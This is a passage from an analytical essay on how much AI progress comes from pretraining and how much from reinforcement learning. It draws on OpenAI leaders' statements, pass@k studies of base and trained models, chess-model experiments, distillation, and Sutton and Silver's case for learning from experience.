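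Kourabi and Patel also reject the idea that pretraining is dead, pointing to the significant gains that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google had made from scaling it up. They estimate that Google used less than 5% as much compute for post-training Gemini 2.5 Pro as for pretraining it, and that the share for Gemini 3 was larger but still small by other laboratories' standards. By the same firm's estimates, OpenAI kept up for 18 months on an old base model, and Google caught up with OpenAI using relatively little reinforcement learning.

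### The base models of GPT-5.5 and GPT-6

OpenAI released GPT-5.5, codenamed Spud, on 23 April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* calls GPT-5.5's base model the first that OpenAI had fully retrained since GPT-4.5. This implies that no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a completely new base, which fits the estimate of a shared one. It does not confirm that the old base was GPT-4o's, and "fully" allows for partial updates in between.

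Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that GPT-5.5 was a "faster, sharper thinker for fewer tokens" than GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026). A better base model might reduce the tokens needed to reach an answer, but so might more reinforcement learning, as Ord's comparison of o3 with o1 suggests. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the new base model contributed without a version of GPT-5.5 trained on the old one.

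At the same launch Pachocki said, "I think the last two years have been surprisingly slow", as reported in Natural 20's *I would say, like, I think the last two years have been* (2026). Brockman said nearly the same in Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and expected the pace to increase. Both men were speaking of AI progress as a whole, and neither blamed pretraining in these remarks, so they were not admitting that reliance on an old base model had held OpenAI back. They were also presenting a new model, which would look better if earlier progress had been slow.

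OpenAI has disclosed even less about GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was "a new pre-train". Brockman replied that the company was not discussing internal details or architecture, but he said that this was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. The GPU count alone cannot show that pretraining compute is rising quickly again, because that also depends on how long the run lasted and how OpenAI divided it between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

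### Chen's defence, and tasks that are hard to grade

Chen gave his fullest defence of pretraining in a June 2026 interview, *OpenAI's Research Playbook*. Asked about the view that "pre-training is dead", he said that people had announced the end of scaling many times, and that each time there was a real bottleneck, which better engineering or a new research idea overcame. He said scaling had "held for almost 10 orders of magnitude", a factor of about ten billion, and he saw no reason for it to stop.

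This is the only one of these statements that directly addresses whether prediction error still falls with compute, but it supports a weaker conclusion than Chen draws from it. The equation predicts the result of scaling up a given method with enough data, whereas Chen describes researchers who keep changing the method so that the trend can continue. Altman made a similar point as a joke in February 2024, when he posted that scaling laws are "decided by god" but that the technical staff determine the constants. A trend that depends on new ideas may well last, but its success over ten orders of magnitude is then partly due to good research, which nobody can extrapolate with an equation.

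In the same interview, Chen said that reinforcement learning is least directly applicable in "fields where things are hard to grade". His example was creative writing, where two experts can disagree completely about which of two pieces is better. Researchers were working on extending it to such fields, but Chen did not say that they had succeeded.

Chen and Pachocki had discussed a related problem in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching*, a joint interview with the investment firm a16z in September 2025. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, OpenAI pretrained each model on a large amount of text and then used benchmarks to measure how well it generalized to particular tasks. With reinforcement learning, OpenAI can train a model to become an expert in a chosen field. The model may then get an extremely good score that does not "indicate as great generalization to other things". Users who work in other fields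 may therefore notice little improvement, even if benchmark scores rise quickly.

They also argued that the line between checkable and open-ended work fades as problems get longer. Someone trying to prove a Millennium Prize problem has to decide which fields of mathematics might matter, whether physics offers any inspiration, and what research programme to follow, and none of those choices can be checked against a known answer. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof a year later supports them on this point, but a finished proof can still be checked, unlike a story of any length.

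OpenAI's leaders did not treat reinforcement learning as a replacement for pretraining either. OpenAI had worked on reinforcement learning before language models, but its researchers struggled for years to find an environment that connected it to the real world, until pretraining on human language gave them one.

### Ideas, compute and data in 2026

In a July 2026 interview on the podcast Invest Like The Best, Altman described progress as a series of bottlenecks, according to Wallstreetcn's *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*. OpenAI first lacked ideas, then compute once the direction was clear, then good data after it had used up what was available. He said compute was now the main constraint again, although the previous six months had also brought major research advances. He also said that the checks OpenAI runs before one large training run now take as much compute as training a whole model did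 18 months earlier.

Altman comes closest to agreeing with Sutskever when he says that data ran short at one point. That shortage might have made pretraining fall behind the forecast for a while, and Altman did not say how OpenAI got past it. The growth in compute makes it unlikely that the company is cutting back on training overall, but the added compute may have gone to any stage of training.

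In August Altman discussed the gap between what models can do and how people use them. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports that after GPT-4 he had expected AI to upend the software industry quickly, but now thought he had underestimated the inertia of companies and individuals. He still copied and pasted by hand when dealing with email, although OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, could do it for him. If habits change this slowly, users may notice little from a better model even when the improvement is large. By October the emphasis had moved to thinking time, or test-time compute, which the introduction to his Cheeky Pint interview, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), credits with making large groups of agents possible.

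Altman made these statements while leading a company that has committed to buying enormous amounts of compute. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* lists Nvidia, AMD, Samsung and Oracle among OpenAI's partners in 2025. 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年* reports that Altman expects a modest profit on trillions of dollars of revenue to pay for training large models. Podcast Alpha's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Undershot Compute* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "badly undershot" by buying too little compute. Those purchases pay off if more compute keeps producing better models, whether it goes into pretraining, reinforcement learning or thinking time, so he has little commercial reason to say that any one of them is best.

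Altman did not claim in any of these statements that RL compute now matters most. His remark about the "old world" comes closest, but he followed it with a plan for a bigger pretrained model. Kourabi and Patel came nearer to that claim when they wrote that "major capability gains are coming from ramping RL compute". Within OpenAI, the researcher Dan Roberts went further than Altman in a May 2025 talk, describing a future in which reinforcement learning would take more compute than pretraining. He was forecasting how OpenAI would divide its compute, and reinforcement learning could take the larger share either because it produces larger gains or because, as Ord calculated, each further gain from it needs so much more compute.

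## Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or brings out what imitation supplied

A company's division of compute does not show which abilities come from which kind of training. Yet many people reason from the success of o1 and o3 to a conclusion about imitation itself, roughly like this:

1. Reasoning models solve problems that their base models cannot solve.
2. Reinforcement learning accounts for the difference.
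3. It must therefore have taught the models something absent from the human data.
4. So imitation cannot be the foundation of general AI.

A base model might already solve a hard problem once in fifty attempts, in which case reinforcement learning made an existing ability reliable. Other training between the base model and the finished product might also explain part of the improvement. And if reinforcement learning did teach something new, that may have been possible only because the model had first learned by imitation.

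### Measuring ability over many attempts

Accuracy on a single attempt cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that rarely shows it. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts (ordinary accuracy is pass@1).

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves each of them 2% of the time. The chance that 100 attempts at one problem all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, so pass@100 is about 87%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves one problem 90% of the time and never solves the other.

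| Attempts (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 10 | 18% | 50% |
| 35 | 51% | 50% |
| 100 | 87% | 50% |

The trained model is the better choice for anyone who wants a single answer. A high pass@100 is of little practical use unless someone can tell which of the 100 attempts is correct. But the base model could sometimes solve both problems, and after training it could no longer solve one of them.

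### Base models that catch up

Real models can behave like this example. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with versions that other teams had trained on verifiable rewards (*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). For mathematics, they mainly used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Meta's Llama model with 8 billion. They also tested programming and questions about images.

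The trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model was ahead by about 9% at k = 128. Some trained models lost initial leads of nearly 30%. The team also measured how likely the base models were to write the trained models' solutions, and concluded that the base models could already produce them.

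These results contradict the claim that reasoning models solve problems their base models cannot, at least for the models studied. Some of the training was brief, with one programming model receiving 832 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that larger-scale training might do better. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on o1 or o3, because OpenAI has not released their base models.

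In June 2025, Wen, Liu and colleagues replied in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone who guesses at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting it. They counted an attempt as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought were correct. They used a small DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning and checked by hand that its judgements were reliable. By this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, a trained model that Yue and colleagues had also tested, beat its base model at every k up to 1,024.

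Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound reasoning does. In a large group of attempts, the average advantages under GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero, are

sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

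where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If p is 0.2, α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, sound attempts get an average advantage of +1.46 and unsound ones −0.36. Training therefore favours sound reasoning as long as it reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. But this only explains how sound reasoning becomes more common in a model that already produces some of it.

Guessing does not fully explain the earlier result either. Yue and colleagues had read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it solved. They found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 problems from a school mathematics set and, leaving out one unclear case, for 5 of 6 from the AIME. The samples are small, but base models also caught up in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test. Wen and colleagues cite another team's model that kept its lead on recent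 programming problems, so the outcome probably depends on the model and the test.

### Problems with no correct attempt

Reinforcement learning has trouble with problems the base model never solves, because a group of attempts that all fail gives it nothing to reinforce. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a group of 16 contains at least one correct answer 28% of the time. If the chance is one in 10,000, only about one group in 600 contains one.

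A model can learn to solve problems that are initially beyond its ability by learning from easier ones. IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* reports that the company's Granite-3.3-8B gradually learned to solve mathematics and programming problems it had failed to solve when reinforcement learning began.

A teacher can also supply the missing solutions. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to see which ones it could solve. They then chose 20 problems, half just within the model's reach and half just beyond it, and fine-tuned the model on solutions from a teacher. Finally, they ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times on each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

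Reinforcement learning with the curriculum raised average pass@256 on three mathematics tests by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while reinforcement learning without it lowered the average by 0.5 points. Across the five models, the originals had failed a test problem in all 256 attempts in 538 cases. The new versions solved 226 of these, leaving 312. Cai and colleagues report 350 unsolved cases after training, so the new versions also failed in 38 cases where the originals had succeeded.

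Some of the 226 may be due to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 256 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts 37% of the time, so the original models might have solved some of the problems they failed if they had been sampled again. The counts also fit poorly with the paper's percentages, which imply that one original model left 53 problems unsolved, while the count is 86. Still, a rise of almost ten points in pass@256 is hard to explain as only a sharpening of what the models could already do.

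The teacher's solutions gave the model examples to imitate, so the result doesn't show that reward alone produced the new abilities. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's coverage, measured by pass@256 on the 2025 AIME, from 12.2% to 36.7%, a slightly larger gain than with the curriculum. It lowered a Llama model's score on the same measure from 20% to 10%.

### How the two kinds of training combine in chess

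Nobody outside the laboratories knows exactly what data most large models were pretrained on, so it is hard to tell what reinforcement learning added. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* by training their own models on chess. The models had between 5 million and 1 billion weights and were first trained to predict moves in human games from the website Lichess. The researchers then fine-tuned them on sample lines of play, which served as a chain of thought written in moves instead of words. For reinforcement learning they used chess puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

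The researchers could predict a model's puzzle accuracy after reinforcement learning from its pretraining error. Their formula has the form

accuracy ≈ f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C / C₀)

where L is pretraining error, N the number of weights, T the number of pretraining tokens, C the RL compute and C₀ a fixed reference amount. This is the kind of straight line that Ord fitted to OpenAI's charts, but here its height and slope both depend on pretraining. Lower pretraining error went with higher accuracy at the same RL compute, and models that had seen more human games improved faster for each tenfold increase in it.

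When compute was scarce, it was better to spend nearly all of it on imitation, because reinforcement learning gained little from a weak starting point. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million weights. Under the formula, the best share is about 20% for a model with 50 million weights and 28% for one with 680 million, each at the budget where that size becomes the best choice.

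These shares may not hold for models as large as OpenAI's. The formula describes accuracy before it levels off, and the team's check outside chess, on mathematics, used a single language model with 1 billion weights. Longer pretraining again led to higher accuracy and faster improvement in that check. The chess results also concern single-attempt accuracy. With 16 attempts per puzzle, reinforcement learning barely helped the larger models, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute.

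The researchers also used the chess models to see which moves reinforcement learning made more likely. On easy puzzles, these were mostly correct moves that the fine-tuned model already preferred. On hard puzzles, reinforcement learning sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% to one of the three most likely, but it also made wrong moves more likely. Shen and colleagues call the promotion of an unlikely correct move "tail discovery". But a model that chooses a move 4% of the time has a 98% chance of choosing it at least once in 100 attempts, so Yue and colleagues would say the base model already had the ability. The two teams disagree mainly about when a rare behaviour counts as an ability.

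Brown believes reasoning models also depended on strong pretraining. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said applying the method to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, would have achieved almost nothing. He compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess for a thousand years. This is his judgement, not an experimental result, but it fits the weak gains of the poorly pretrained chess models.

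### Imitating synthetic reasoning

Developers now do much of their mid-training, the stage of imitation just before reinforcement learning, on synthetic reasoning written by other models. In one version, Facebook Research's *Thinking Mid-training*, a model adds the missing thoughts to ordinary pretraining text, and a second model learns to write both the thoughts and the text. A short round of reinforcement learning then improves the thoughts, with another language model as judge. The resulting model reasons better both before and after the usual reinforcement learning.

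Millidge thinks people badly underestimate mid-training. According to 张's *我们距离RSI还有多远*, a Chinese account of the September 2026 discussion hosted by Patel, Millidge said that mid-training takes a model 80% of the way to its final state after reinforcement learning. The account does not explain how he measured this, so the figure is best treated as an informed estimate. It agrees with the breakdown for the programming olympiad, in which fine-tuning added far more points than reinforcement learning.

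If Millidge is right, comparing a base model with a finished reasoning model overstates what reinforcement learning contributed. The other 80% need not have come from human writing, though. A model trained by reinforcement learning may have written the synthetic reasoning, in which case later models get its discoveries by imitation. In the same discussion, John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder now at Thinking Machines, said that so many open models learn from the output of Anthropic's Claude that they all write like it.

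*DeepSeek-R1* describes small models trained by distillation, meaning that they learned to imitate R1's written solutions. They did better than the standard fine-tuned versions of the same models, and they can also beat similar models trained directly by reinforcement learning. A small model trained that way learns only from problems it sometimes solves, whereas R1's solutions show it every step of problems it might never have solved. Yue and colleagues found that distillation could give a model new ways of reasoning, which reinforcement learning in their tests did not.

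Imitation can teach a small model to reason, and may even be the better method for that model. But R1 first had to learn to write the solutions that the small model imitates, and it did so in large part through reinforcement learning. Distillation is evidence that imitation is a powerful way to pass on reasoning, but it provides little evidence about how to surpass the best existing teacher.

### What new theorems show

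New mathematics seems to be better evidence that a model has gone beyond its human data, but imitation could also produce it. A model trained by imitation learns which steps tend to follow which others, and can put familiar steps together in an order that nobody has written down. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, for example, cannot be a copy of a published answer, because nobody had published one, but it might still be a new combination of steps the model learned from human work.

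Suppose a proof takes 100 steps and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing the proof is about one in 10³⁰. If reinforcement learning raises the chance of getting each step right to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and depend on one another, but the example shows how reinforcement learning could make a nearly impossible proof achievable without teaching the model any new steps. No realistic number of attempts would let the base model catch up, so on very long problems the improvement would look like a new ability when measured by pass@k.

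A new theorem shows that the whole system can go beyond known results, but not which stage of training made this possible. To find out, a laboratory would have to test the base model, the mid-trained model and the finished model on the same problem, with the same computing power and tools. OpenAI has published no such comparison for its proof.

### Sutton's and Silver's case for experience

In a 2025 essay, David Silver and Richard Sutton argued that AI was entering an "era of experience", in which systems would learn mainly from the results of their own actions rather than by imitating people. Silver led the work on DeepMind's AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

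Human writing contains only what people have already discovered or imagined, and a model that only predicts that writing cannot test whether it is true. A learner that acts in the world can discover that its teachers were wrong. It also never runs out of data, because as it improves it reaches situations that a weaker learner would not. AlphaGo started by imitating human games of Go, while AlphaZero learned without human games and became stronger.

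Sutton also argues from his "big world hypothesis", which Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* describes as the view that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. If so, whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation, which it must keep correcting as it goes. Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. An agent cannot learn what it will meet next from more text generated by existing models, even if that text improves its results on today's tests.

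o1 meets part of this standard, since it learned from the results of its own attempts. But it began with human text, and a language model could hardly begin without it. In Go, even two players who move at random will finish a game, and one of them will win. A language model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10⁵⁰ of writing a particular ten-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. Shen and colleagues accordingly consider learning from experience alone impractical for language models at present.

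Self-play does not remove this difficulty. Brown told Latent Space that it works in Go and chess because they are two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can expect to beat. Mathematics has no such opponent, and he expects self-play there to produce very strange behaviour.

o1 also stopped learning when OpenAI released it. It can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but its weights stay the same. For Sutton this is a basic fault, because he thinks all learning is continual. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a related point about the way laboratories train models in advance to use web browsers or spreadsheets. If AI could soon learn on the job as people do, he writes, "this whole approach of training on verifiable outcomes is doomed".

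The gap between training and use is already getting shorter. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said in the September discussion that the coding company Cursor tests a new version of its model every five hours and releases it if it is better. He also said that models begin to lose older abilities after hundreds of small updates by imitation. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of them but adds little new knowledge. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from one base eventually stops improving, so developers keep training new base models.

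Sutton considers such forgetting "totally curable" and has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning. He gives language models some credit, estimating that they amount to about a quarter of intelligence. But people have underestimated imitation before. Schulman recalled that in OpenAI's early days, some people thought predicting the next token could not lead to intelligence because the important parts of a text contribute so little to the total error. He said it worked anyway.
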